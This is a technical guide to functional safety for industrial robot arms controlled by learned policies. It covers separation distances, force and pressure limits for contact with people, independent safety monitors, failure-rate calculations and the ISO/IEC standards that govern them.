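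Suppose the example arm is moving at the permitted 1.41 m/s, 2 m from the worker, but has taken a heavy steel part from the wrong drawer and can now brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.5. Together, the worker and the arm could cover 2.62 m before the arm stopped, so they would meet while it was still moving at about 0.5 m/s, even if the sensor were perfect and none of the 0.25 m allowance were needed. A wrong-object failure can therefore make a distance limit inadequate even when the monitor and brakes have no fault.

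The speed formula also treats v as constant until braking starts, but the arm may accelerate during the reaction time. If the policy accelerated the arm at 2.5 m/s² during the 0.15 s reaction time, the arm would be moving at 1.78 m/s when braking started, and the required distance would rise from 2.00 m to 2.51 m. The integrator can include the worst possible acceleration in the calculation or have the controller limit acceleration.

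The sensor must also detect whichever part of the body reaches the robot first. A scanner near the floor sees a worker's legs, but the worker may be leaning forward with an arm outstretched. If C had to cover an arm's length, say 0.85 m, the permitted speed at 2 m would fall from 1.41 to 0.93 m/s. ISO 13855 also requires integrators to consider whether someone could reach over, under, through or around a safeguard. A learned policy makes this assessment harder if it can move the robot's arm to a side of the bench where nobody expected it.

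Finally, the limits rely on people approaching no faster than the integrator assumed. ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling, and applies only to protecting people aged 14 and over. In the 0.71 s the arm takes to stop from 1.41 m/s, someone running at 3 m/s would cover 2.14 m and reach it while it was still moving. Programmed robots have the same limitation, but a learned policy that startles people might make sudden movements more likely.

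Assuming that people approach more slowly makes a robot look more productive, but the assumption needs to be justified. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. In the example cell, that would raise the arm's permitted speed at a separation of 1 m from 0.56 to 0.95 m/s. If the worker actually approached at 1.6 m/s, the arm would need 1.42 m of separation but have only 1 m.

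Legged robots are harder still, because the learned policy can affect the stopping time itself. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and the phase of its gait, and that the robot may be walking towards the light curtain when someone crosses it. Its separation distance therefore rests on the worst stopping time measured in tests, and is not a certified figure. (A humanoid may also fall over when told to stop.)

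### Limiting stopping time and distance

The simplest way to handle untested poses and loads is to use worst-case stopping data everywhere. Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires manufacturers of some robots to supply stopping data measured at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. An integrator who uses the longest stopping time and distance doesn't need to predict the policy's poses, as long as the load stays within the robot's rating. However, the arm will then usually have to run more slowly, or be given more space, than its actual movements require.

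The new edition also defines stopping-time limiting and stopping-distance limiting, two safety functions that offer a better solution. A controller with these functions estimates how much time or distance the arm would need to stop from its current motion, and keeps the speed low enough to stay within a set limit. The measurement requirement applies only to robots that lack these functions.

In the example cell, the integrator might cap the speed at 1 m/s, the braking time at 0.4 s and the braking distance at 0.20 m. The person could then cover 0.88 m and the arm 0.35 m, so 1.48 m of separation, including C, would be enough in any pose. If the heavy steel part reduced the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the controller would have to hold the arm to 0.6 m/s to stop within 0.4 s. The policy could still pick up the wrong part, but it could no longer push the stopping time past what the integrator had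 allowed for.

This improves on predicting the policy's behaviour by limiting it instead, but the controller still needs the right figure for the load. If someone entered 2 kg during installation and the arm picks up 8 kg, the estimate may be wrong unless the robot can detect the difference. An integrator should ask how the robot handles this, and probably test it with the heaviest object in any drawer the arm can open.

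### The cost of frequent stops

A robot that stops whenever anybody comes near may be safe but not worth buying. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work beside recorded human motion. Under the conventional speed formula, the robot averaged 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps. Controllers that predict how the distance between robot and person will change can do much better.

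Results from a real production line are better. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used learned controllers to insert and solder motor cables on an unfenced line. They recorded the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data to compare safety rules. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table added 23% to production time. An SSM zone that grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the arm added 11%. A neural network that detected obstacles in 3D added 9%, partly because it let the arm keep moving at reduced speed when people were nearby. That network is an uncertified prototype, so 11% is the better estimate of how much time SSM might add.

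These robots followed a fixed sequence of tasks, with learning confined to a few steps. A more general policy would probably cause more stops, because its path is harder to predict. If the protective field can't follow the robot's arm, it has to cover everywhere the arm might go. Suppose a programmed task used 0.5 m of the arm's reach while a policy could use 0.9 m. With 0.88 m added for a person walking and 0.85 m for their outstretched arm, the radius of the field would grow from 2.23 to 2.63 m. The field would cover 39% more floor, so more passers-by would walk into it.

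Shrinking the field lowers the permitted speed but doesn't necessarily slow production. Bajrami and colleagues used cameras to record where people walked around two working cells, then looked for the field size that would lose the least time. In one cell they cut the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9%. With the example cell's parameters, the same cut would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, so any gain would have to come from fewer interruptions.

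Two cells is a small sample. The companies were reluctant to change a safety setup that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. That reluctance matters more when developers retrain the policy. If the integrator has fitted the field closely around the arm's usual movements, an update that changes those movements could make the field too small. A field that covers the arm's entire restricted space would still be large enough, but it causes more stops every day.

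## Force and pressure limits when contact is allowed

Speed and separation monitoring alone doesn't let the example arm hand a part directly to the worker. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact if the integrator keeps the force and pressure on each region of the body below set limits. In practice this mostly means limiting speed, because the force of an impact peaks before the robot can react.

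### Two masses and a spring

The standard model of a collision has two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass m_R, the share of its mass that takes part in the impact. The other is the effective mass m_H of the body part. The spring represents soft tissue with stiffness k. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit in steps equivalent to these:

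1. The robot hits a stationary body part at speed v, with kinetic energy ½m_R v².
2. The tissue compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
3. Together they now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass.
4. The compressed tissue holds the missing energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).
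5. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

v = F/√(μk)

Under a common rule, a robot's effective mass is half its moving mass plus its payload, which is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg for the example arm. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so the reduced mass μ of the arm and hand is 0.57 kg. With a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 280 N, the arm may hit a free hand at up to 1.35 m/s.

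In this model the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k), about 4 milliseconds here. A robot that detects contact and stops reacts much more slowly. The robot in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reacted within 100 milliseconds. Such a reaction can shorten the push that follows an impact, but the peak force depends on the arm's speed at contact.

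Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that the official limit is too cautious, partly because it assumes a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues' derivation answers the objection about rebound, because any rebound happens after the tissue has reached its greatest compression and so can't change the peak force.

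Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person. By the same formula, someone who swings a hand into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s would feel about 330 N, which is over the limit. Thumm and colleagues therefore assume, as most work on force limiting does, that people don't actively move into a painful contact.

### Where the limits come from

The force and pressure limits come largely from the University of Mainz study that also supports the Class I force limit. The researchers pressed on 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain. Blunt contact too gentle to hurt is usually assumed to be too gentle to injure. ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that the data are limited and that the values may change.

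The Mainz tests used slow, sustained pressure, whereas a collision starts with a brief impact. Because tissue tolerates more force for a short time, ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits for transient contact, which lasts under half a second, at least twice as high as those for slow contact. For the hand, the limit rises from 140 N to 280 N. Zanella and colleagues apply no such increase to the skull, forehead or face.

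Zanella et al. and Hartmann et al. both report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 keeps the earlier limits unchanged. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the body model. The first three columns of numbers below come from that paper, and the last two come from applying the formula to the example arm.

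| Body region | Slow-contact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

The face is the main difficulty, because if the worker might lean into the arm's path, the limit for free contact drops to a tenth of the limit for the hand. The 2025 edition calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the head and face.

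### When the hand can't move away

Clamping is contact in which a body part cannot recoil, for example because the bench is behind it. The hand then behaves as if it had infinite mass, so μ is the robot's full 12 kg. The example arm exerts 280 N at 0.30 m/s and 140 N at 0.15 m/s, which is a ninth of the speed limit for a free hand.

According to Zanella and colleagues, the official method lowers the force limit for sustained contact but keeps the same mass model. For the example arm, a 140 N limit and a reduced mass of 0.57 kg permit a speed of 0.68 m/s. If the hand couldn't move, the formula gives a force of about 640 N at that speed. This looks like a serious gap, and an integrator should use the robot's full effective mass wherever clamping is possible.

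A free hand can also become clamped if the arm pushes it against something. At 1.35 m/s the example arm has 11 J of kinetic energy, and the tissue of a free hand absorbs only about 0.5 J of it. At the moment of greatest compression, the arm and hand are moving together at 1.29 m/s. Even if the arm began to brake immediately, it would travel another 0.33 m, so the higher limit makes sense only if there is at least that much clear space behind the hand.

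The wording of ISO/TS 15066 has made clamping harder to assess. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in their critique, *ISO/TS 15066*, that the specification defines transient contact in one place as contact where the body part can recoil, and in another as contact that must also be short. Many collaborative robots back away after a collision, so they may trap a hand only briefly. One assessor might apply the transient limit and the free-hand formula to this brief clamping, while another applies the slow-contact limit.

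Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial robots into a device that measures the force on a simulated clamped hand. The formula for a hand that is free to move allowed speeds of about 1.25 to 1.29 m/s, but they didn't test these speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the most the device could take. They ran two of the robots at 0.28 m/s, the speed given by the formula for a clamped hand with a limit of 280 N. In the centre of the workspace, the UR10e reached 316 N and the TM5 reached 427 N, although both forces were lower further out.

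Those two robots had effective masses of about 11 kg, close to the example arm's 12 kg. If the example arm exceeded its predicted force by as much as the TM5 did, it would have to slow from 0.30 to about 0.19 m/s to stay within 280 N. For contact with a person's back, the formula was usually conservative. It is reasonable to use the formula to choose a first test speed, but the actual force still needs to be measured.

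### How heavy the arm is at the point of contact

The half-mass rule gives one number for the whole robot, but the effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. It is easy to fold a bent arm by pushing on its hand. If the arm is nearly straight and the push is along its length, the joints can hardly give way and the arm feels much heavier. For a unit direction u, the effective mass m comes from

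1/m = uᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where B is a matrix describing the inertia of the joints and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

The half-mass rule is usually cautious, as Benzi and colleagues argue. Kirschner and colleagues used it to estimate a Franka arm's effective mass at 5.5 kg, whereas the detailed calculation gave 2.9 kg in the pose they tested. But Zanella and colleagues note that the true mass can also exceed the rule's estimate, which makes the speed limit too high.

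A more accurate mass estimate doesn't necessarily produce a safer limit. The half-mass rule gave the Franka arm a speed of 0.40 m/s, at which it pressed the simulated clamped hand with up to 289 N. The more accurate mass gave a speed of 0.55 m/s, and the force reached 413 N. The rule overestimates the mass, which probably made up for things the model leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that a better model would need to include how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking.

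Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if the arm were lighter, which would raise the permitted speed. This could work well for slower contacts. But if the arm hits a hand that is free to move, the controller would have only about 4 milliseconds to act before the force peaked, so an integrator should want impact measurements before relying on it.

### Measuring contact

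Annex N of ISO 10218-2:2025 describes a way to take the contact measurements that section 6.3.3 requires. The integrator places an instrument where the robot might strike a person, fitted with a spring and a layer of damping material chosen to imitate the body region. The robot then hits the instrument under worst-case conditions. Hartmann and colleagues note that choosing the critical points depends on the integrator's experience, and suggest that simulation could help find them.

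Kirschner and colleagues needed about six measurement trials to find a suitable speed for one contact point and one body part, which took 0.87 hours including setup. Three contact points and two body parts would take 5.22 hours, excluding time to measure how pressure is distributed or change the robot's path. They concluded that this process makes flexible workcells uneconomical, since a change to the cell may require new measurements.

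They recommend preparing maps of the forces a robot produces at different speeds and positions. An integrator could look up a promising speed and confirm it in a few trials. Such a map could be especially useful with a learned policy, because it describes the arm and doesn't assume a particular path. It would still need to cover the tools and objects the arm might be holding.

### Edges, corners and blades

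The limits apply to blunt contact over an area of about 1 cm² or more. A force of 140 N over 1 cm² is a pressure of 140 N/cm², but over 0.1 cm² it is 1,400 N/cm². If pressure is the stricter limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, provided the force stays within its own limit. This is a good reason to round and pad a gripper. For sharp shapes, ISO/TS 15066 advises avoiding contact.

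That advice is hard to follow in a workplace with screwdrivers and circuit boards. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues therefore tested what happens when a sharp object hits a clamped hand (*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, 2024). They dropped weighted aluminium shapes (a wedge, a pointed corner and a sheet 1.5 mm thick) onto pig claws in 351 tests and chicken drumsticks in 117. Injuries ranged from marks on the skin to cuts and broken bones.

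Thumm and colleagues used the results to set energy limits for a clamped hand, alongside the standard's limit for blunt contact. The last column gives the equivalent speeds for the example arm, calculated as v = √(2E/m) with m = 12 kg.

| Shape | Energy limit E | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.29 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.14 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.09 m/s |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s |

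A hand is much less easily injured when it is free to move. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung the same shapes on a pendulum into pig feet mounted on a second pendulum 720 times. Across all speeds, which went up to 2 m/s, about 46% of the impacts cut the skin and 19 caused deeper injuries. Below 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts. At those speeds, the pointed corner also caused none when the struck pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, similar to a hand and forearm, but it cut the skin in 17% of impacts when the mass was 6.4 kg.

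Dead animal tissue does not perfectly match a living hand. Pig skin can be thicker than human skin, and heat treatment during slaughter toughens it, so people may be cut at lower speeds than pig skin is. The researchers used chicken skin as a second reference because it is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand. Most of the impacts were also head-on. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, a 2026 follow-up on shearing contacts, examines whether head-on tests are conservative enough when an edge slides across the skin.

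The wedge and the corner had 90° angles with blunted edges, and none of the shapes was a knife. These tests therefore cannot justify any safe speed for the example arm to carry an open craft knife towards the worker. The integrator has to prevent that contact altogether.

### Is 250 mm/s slow enough?

A speed limit of 250 mm/s is common in robot safety, and ISO 10218-2:2025 sets it as the maximum for its reduced-speed safety function. Thumm and colleagues read the standard's final draft as treating any contact below this speed as safe. They object that heavy arms can still exceed the force limits and that sharp objects can still injure people. Hartmann and colleagues describe reduced speed only as a safety function, with a separate duty to measure contact, so on their account an integrator cannot rely on the 250 mm/s limit alone.

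The formula shows where the objection applies. At 250 mm/s, a blunt arm of any weight would exert at most 53 N on a free hand, because the light hand moves out of the way. If the hand is clamped, the force depends heavily on the arm's weight. An effective mass of 4.2 kg is enough to reach the sustained-contact limit of 140 N, and 16.7 kg is enough to reach the transient limit of 280 N. The example arm would exert about 237 N on a clamped hand, which is within the transient limit but above the sustained one. It would also hit a free face with about 123 N, nearly twice the limit.

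At 250 mm/s, the example arm has 0.375 J of kinetic energy, almost 19 times the limit that Thumm and colleagues use for a hand clamped by a pointed corner. Limiting speed to 250 mm/s gives more protection with Class I robots, because their mass and force are limited too.

### What a learned policy changes

A learned policy can choose a grasp, object, pose or contact point that the integrator did not test, and so produce a contact whose force and pressure nobody has measured.

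If the worker in the example cell asks for a screwdriver, the policy might pick it up by the shaft, with the rounded handle facing the worker, or by the handle, with the tip facing the worker. The limits for blunt contact apply only to the first grasp, but a reward model that scores successful delivery may well rate the two equally, because both deliver the right tool at the same speed.

A heavier object also lowers the speed limit for a clamped hand, but it barely changes the limit for a free hand. If the policy picks up an 8 kg steel part instead of a 2 kg one, the arm's effective mass rises from 12 to 18 kg. At the old limit of 0.15 m/s, the arm would then produce about 171 N on a clamped hand instead of 140 N. Straightening the arm, for example to reach something at the back of a drawer, can have a similar effect with the same payload.

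The robot can clamp a person without touching them. If the arm pushes a drawer shut while a worker's fingers are inside, the drawer front clamps the fingers against the cabinet. An integrator who measured only the clamping force between the gripper and the bench would have missed this, especially if the original task involved opening drawers but not closing them.

The paperwork has the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instruction handbook for a PFL application must now state the contact areas and effective masses. For a policy that chooses its own objects, the integrator can honestly give only worst-case values, and those require a limit on what the robot can pick up. (Force limits also say nothing about hazards other than impact, such as a hot workpiece.)

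### Slower robots and fewer sharp objects

The most dependable remedy is to assume the worst contact the cell allows. For a clamped hand and an 8 kg payload, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.12 m/s, before any correction based on measurements. At that speed, a 0.6 m delivery takes 5 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds at 1 m/s. If the face could also be clamped, the same delivery would take about 11 seconds.

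Zanella and colleagues calculated how much cautious assumptions about contact reduce the permitted speed of a Franka arm. Their baseline used the effective mass for each pose and assumed that the body part was free to move. For contact with a hand, the half-mass rule reduced the permitted speed to 90% of the baseline, allowing for clamping reduced it to 26%, and the two together reduced it to 14%. If the body part at risk was also unknown, so that contact with the face had to be assumed, the speed fell to 5%. Most of the reduction comes from possible clamping and uncertainty about the body part, so removing places where a hand could be trapped may raise the permitted speed more than refining the mass estimate.

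An integrator can use position limits to define safety-rated zones that keep the arm well away from walls and benches, or slow it down near them. The higher limits for free contact can then apply elsewhere, and the integrator doesn't have to predict the policy's path. However, the zones reduce the usable workspace, and an arm that has to reach into drawers can't avoid every surface.

Restricting objects is often cheaper. Besides locking the knife drawer, the integrator can sheathe tips and blades and supply small parts in rounded trays. A padded gripper also helps if the object doesn't stick out beyond the padding. But a company may have bought a learned policy so that the robot could handle whatever objects it encountered, and each new object would need a check and possibly another round of measurements.

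Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026) note in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a person pinned against a wall by a robot may not be able to get free even after it stops. Their controller makes the joints less stiff as the robot's energy approaches a set limit, so that the person can push the arm away. They tested it on a TALOS humanoid. A controller like this could run beneath a learned policy, but someone would still have to choose an energy limit that suits the sharpest object the robot might hold.

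The robot can also slow down only when people are near. Thumm and colleagues compared several approaches in simulation, using recorded movements of six people working close to an arm. An arm held below 250 mm/s at all times covered 38.5% of its planned path. Slowing to that speed only when someone was within 0.73 m of the robot's base raised this to 64.5%. Neither method protects against sharp objects. A controller that tracked the person and kept the contact energy within the limits for a clamped body part reached about 82%, and one that could also rule out clamping at run time reached about 93%. Those gains depend on tracking the person reliably and setting the right energy limit for whatever the arm is holding.

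## Safety-rated monitoring around an uncertified policy

Limits on speed, distance and force protect people only if something enforces them when the policy's commands would break them. The usual approach is to leave the policy uncertified and add a separate safety controller that can overrule it. The policy runs on an ordinary computer and sends motion commands to the arm. The safety controller measures the arm's speed, position and force, and stops the arm if any of them passes its limit.

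The safety controller normally has two redundant channels. Each takes its own sensor readings, does its own calculations and can stop the arm without the other. The channels also compare results, and the arm stops if they disagree, since one of them is probably faulty.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. In its test cell, a light curtain detects a person, a safety-rated controller evaluates the signal, and the robot stops. The robot also has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the engineers left it out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence.

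### From a command to a stop

Suppose the integrator of the example cell sets a speed limit of 1 m/s, and the policy commands 1.3 m/s on the way to a drawer.

1. The robot's ordinary controller turns the command into motor currents, and the arm accelerates at 2.5 m/s².
2. Both safety channels calculate the tool's speed from separate joint sensors. When it passes 1 m/s, each channel demands a stop.
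3. Braking starts 0.05 s later, by which time the arm is moving at about 1.13 m/s. (The delay is shorter than the cell's usual 0.15 s because the system doesn't have to detect a person first.)
4. The arm comes to rest after another 0.45 s. It has travelled about 0.31 m since it passed the limit.
5. The safety controller holds the arm still until somebody resets it, so the policy can't just repeat the command.

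The limit is therefore a trigger, and the arm can briefly exceed it. If the separation calculation assumes that the arm never moves faster than 1 m/s, the integrator has to set the trigger at about 0.87 m/s.

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. On a typical arm, mechanical brakes then stop the joints.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake, then removes the power once the arm is at rest.
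- Category 2 also uses the motors to brake, but leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but the arm may leave its planned path while the brakes take hold. Category 1 gives more control but relies on the motor drives, so the safety controller should check that the arm is slowing as expected and cut the power if it isn't. Category 2 is convenient when a robot only has to wait for a worker to step away, but the system must then monitor for unwanted movement, a function called monitored standstill. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the 2025 additions to Part 1 of ISO 10218.

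### Performance levels and failure rates

A safety function has failed dangerously if it would not stop the robot when required. ISO 13849-1 ties each performance level to a range of average rates of dangerous failure, and the safety integrity levels in IEC 62061 use matching ranges.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
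| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The example arm needs PL d. At the highest rate of dangerous failure that PL d allows, a function in continuous use would fail this way about once in 114 years.

Engineers estimate the rate from the structure of the system, the failure rate of each channel, the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect, and the likelihood that one cause disables both channels. For two similar channels, a rough formula is

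rate ≈ βλ + (1 − β)²(1 − DC)λ²T

- λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel.
- β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once.
- DC, the diagnostic coverage, is the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect.
- T is the working life of the system.

If each channel fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, λ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and one channel alone would fall in the range for PL c. With two channels, β = 10%, DC = 90% and a working life of 20 years, the rate drops to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within PL d. About three-quarters of that rate comes from shared causes, so a second channel is worth having only if the two are reasonably independent. If half of all failures disabled both channels, the rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, too high for PL d.

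The total rate is then the sum of the rates for detection, evaluation and reaction. In a Siemens emergency-stop design that the humanoid study uses as a reference, detection contributes 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and evaluation 5 × 10⁻⁹. If these parts fed the two-channel system above, the total would barely change, because the part with the highest rate accounts for most of it.

A dangerous failure of the monitor injures nobody until the robot also breaks a limit, and the policy affects how often that happens. Suppose a yearly test finds any hidden fault in the monitor. If the policy breaks a limit only once in ten years, unprotected violations will be about 20 times rarer than dangerous failures of the monitor. If it breaks a limit every hour, almost every dangerous failure will lead to an unprotected violation. Even then, the rate of unprotected incidents shouldn't exceed the monitor's dangerous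 failure rate, provided that somebody notices the first incident after a failure and takes the robot out of service.

The policy can also wear out parts of the safety function by triggering stops. Some stops open contactors, the heavy-duty switches that cut motor power. Suppose 10% of a batch of contactors would fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations. At 80 stops a day for 250 days a year, the standard method gives an average of 650 years before a dangerous failure. At one stop a minute over two eight-hour shifts a day, that average falls to 54 years, and the contactors reach 1.3 million operations in 5.4 years. An integrator should ask how many stops a year were used in the reliability calculation.

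### Why the policy isn't approved this way

Failure rates like these describe hardware that breaks at random. Developers of the software in a conventional safety function write a specification, review the code against it and test each requirement, so the software can be approved without first running for millions of hours.

A trained network doesn't fit this process well. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, don't handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyze. Statistical testing is a possible substitute, though Ladkin notes that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

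It is also slow. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, this chance must be no more than 5% when λ equals 10⁻⁶:

T = ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

That is about 340 robot-years without a single dangerous failure. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

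A fleet of a thousand robots running day and night could accumulate three million hours in about four months, but the count restarts whenever the policy changes. Even a small change in training may matter. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, mentions work from Cambridge in which reordering the same training data produced networks that behaved differently. With weekly updates, the fleet would have only 168,000 hours on each version, enough to show a rate below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in the range for PL a.

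The hours must also resemble the robot's actual use. Three million hours in an empty warehouse provide almost no evidence about people. If a learned detector must recognise a worker who approaches 60 times an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in 60 million approaches. Demonstrating that would take about 180 million approaches without a miss.

This burden arises only if the policy itself must perform a safety function, which it doesn't have to do in the example cell. Even if the policy commands an excessive speed every day, the speed monitor keeps its performance level, provided that the monitor is independent and its parts are rated for that many stops.

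### What breaks the separation

A learned perception system becomes part of a safety function when its output decides whether the robot stops for a person. Suppose a network classifies whatever enters the scanner's field and cancels the stop if it detects a cardboard box. If it misclassifies a crouching worker as a box, the arm keeps moving even though the scanner worked correctly. The same network could safely trigger extra stops, because the scanner would still stop the robot if the network made an error.

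The policy may also be able to change a safety setting, such as the speed limits or, less obviously, the payload. If the controller estimates stopping distance from a payload value that the running program supplies, a policy that sets this value too low weakens the stopping limit.

Shared sensors are another problem. If the policy and the person detector use the same camera, glare or dirt can cause errors in both at once, so the policy may move the arm towards a worker just as the detector fails to detect them. The policy could also block the camera with the arm. A reward for delivering parts doesn't discourage this, and the shortest route might pass in front of the camera.

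A less obvious case is a robot that selects its safety zone from the policy's estimate of the task. The integrator might allow 1 m/s while the arm is fetching from storage and 0.15 m/s while it is handing over a part. If the policy misidentifies the task, the robot can apply the 1 m/s limit next to the worker's hands. Similarly, if the policy classifies a pointed part as blunt, the speed limit near a clamped hand could be about five times too high.

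Robometer's difficulty in distinguishing one drawer from another is a good reason not to trust such estimates. The safety controller should choose the zone from the arm's measured position, and the integrator should set each zone's speed for the most dangerous object available there. In general, the policy should be able to request a stricter limit but never a looser one.

### Checksums and access protection

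The safety controller relies on a list of parameters, such as speed limits, zone boundaries and tool dimensions. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 has a new clause on configuring these parameters, which includes verification mechanisms such as checksums and identifiers. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole list. If someone changes the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, the checksum almost certainly changes. An integrator can record the checksum when validating the cell, and an inspector can later compare it with the one the controller displays.

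A matching checksum shows only that the settings are the ones the integrator validated. If the integrator entered the wrong payload, the checksum will still match. It also doesn't normally cover the policy, so it can match even if the policy's weights have changed completely since the last inspection. Developers would benefit from recording a separate cryptographic fingerprint of the weights.

Access protection controls who can change the settings. The 2025 edition calls for a cyber threat assessment, user authentication and, where the assessment finds a safety risk, encrypted communication. The computer that runs a learned policy should count as an untrusted user. It may read the current speed limit, which could help it avoid stops, but it should not hold a password that lets it change the limit.

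The safety signals don't always need their own cables. The humanoid cell used PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, error checks and a time limit to messages on an ordinary network. If a valid message doesn't arrive in time, the receiver triggers a stop. Heavy traffic from the policy's cameras could delay these messages and cause unnecessary stops, but it shouldn't silently disable the protection.

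### What TR 5469 would accept

ISO and IEC published their main guidance on this subject, the technical report TR 5469, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. Germany adopted the report in July 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The report classifies each use of AI by its influence on a safety function. The robot examples below are illustrations.

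| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions within a safety-related system | A network that decides whether to stop for a person |
| A2 | Works within that system without making such decisions | A network that helps to diagnose a faulty sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the safety-related system | A tool that drafts monitoring software |
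| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy that changes how often the robot needs a stop |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function because of segregation and control | A policy that cannot influence its monitor |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing, and no known set of methods reduces the risk enough for Class III. (These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218.) A deep network is more likely to be in Class II or III. At levels A to C, the report has no solution for Class III technology and permits learning only during development. At level D, an integrator can apply existing safety concepts to any class, and the AI may continue learning in use.

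It therefore matters considerably whether a robot policy is at level C or D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and almost any robot policy could do that. An integrator could still make a good case for level D by separating the sensors, locking the settings and rating the contactors for the largest possible number of stops. Without those precautions, a policy that keeps learning on the factory floor would fall outside what the report supports.

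TR 5469 explicitly describes the arrangement in the example cell: a supervision function that keeps an AI system inside a "safe envelope". It warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI's behaviour ends up copying the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI at all. It also notes that a monitor has to act while a safe state is still within reach, because a moving machine can't respond instantly. (One way to do both is software that edits a command before a stop becomes necessary.)

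In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, objected to the draft's classification because its usage levels ignore the risk of the complete system. A network that stops a 500 kg arm is at the same level as one that stops a small arm too weak to hurt anybody. Ladkin objects that the report treats AI as a source of knowledge that conventional software consults, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands to the machine. A robot policy also sends commands, so the objection has some merit, but it matters less if the policy stays outside the safety function.

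### The unfinished TS 22440

TR 5469 contains only guidance, but ISO and IEC are developing a successor with requirements, the technical specification series TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Developers are meant to use it alongside the existing standards, so it would not replace PL d for a robot.

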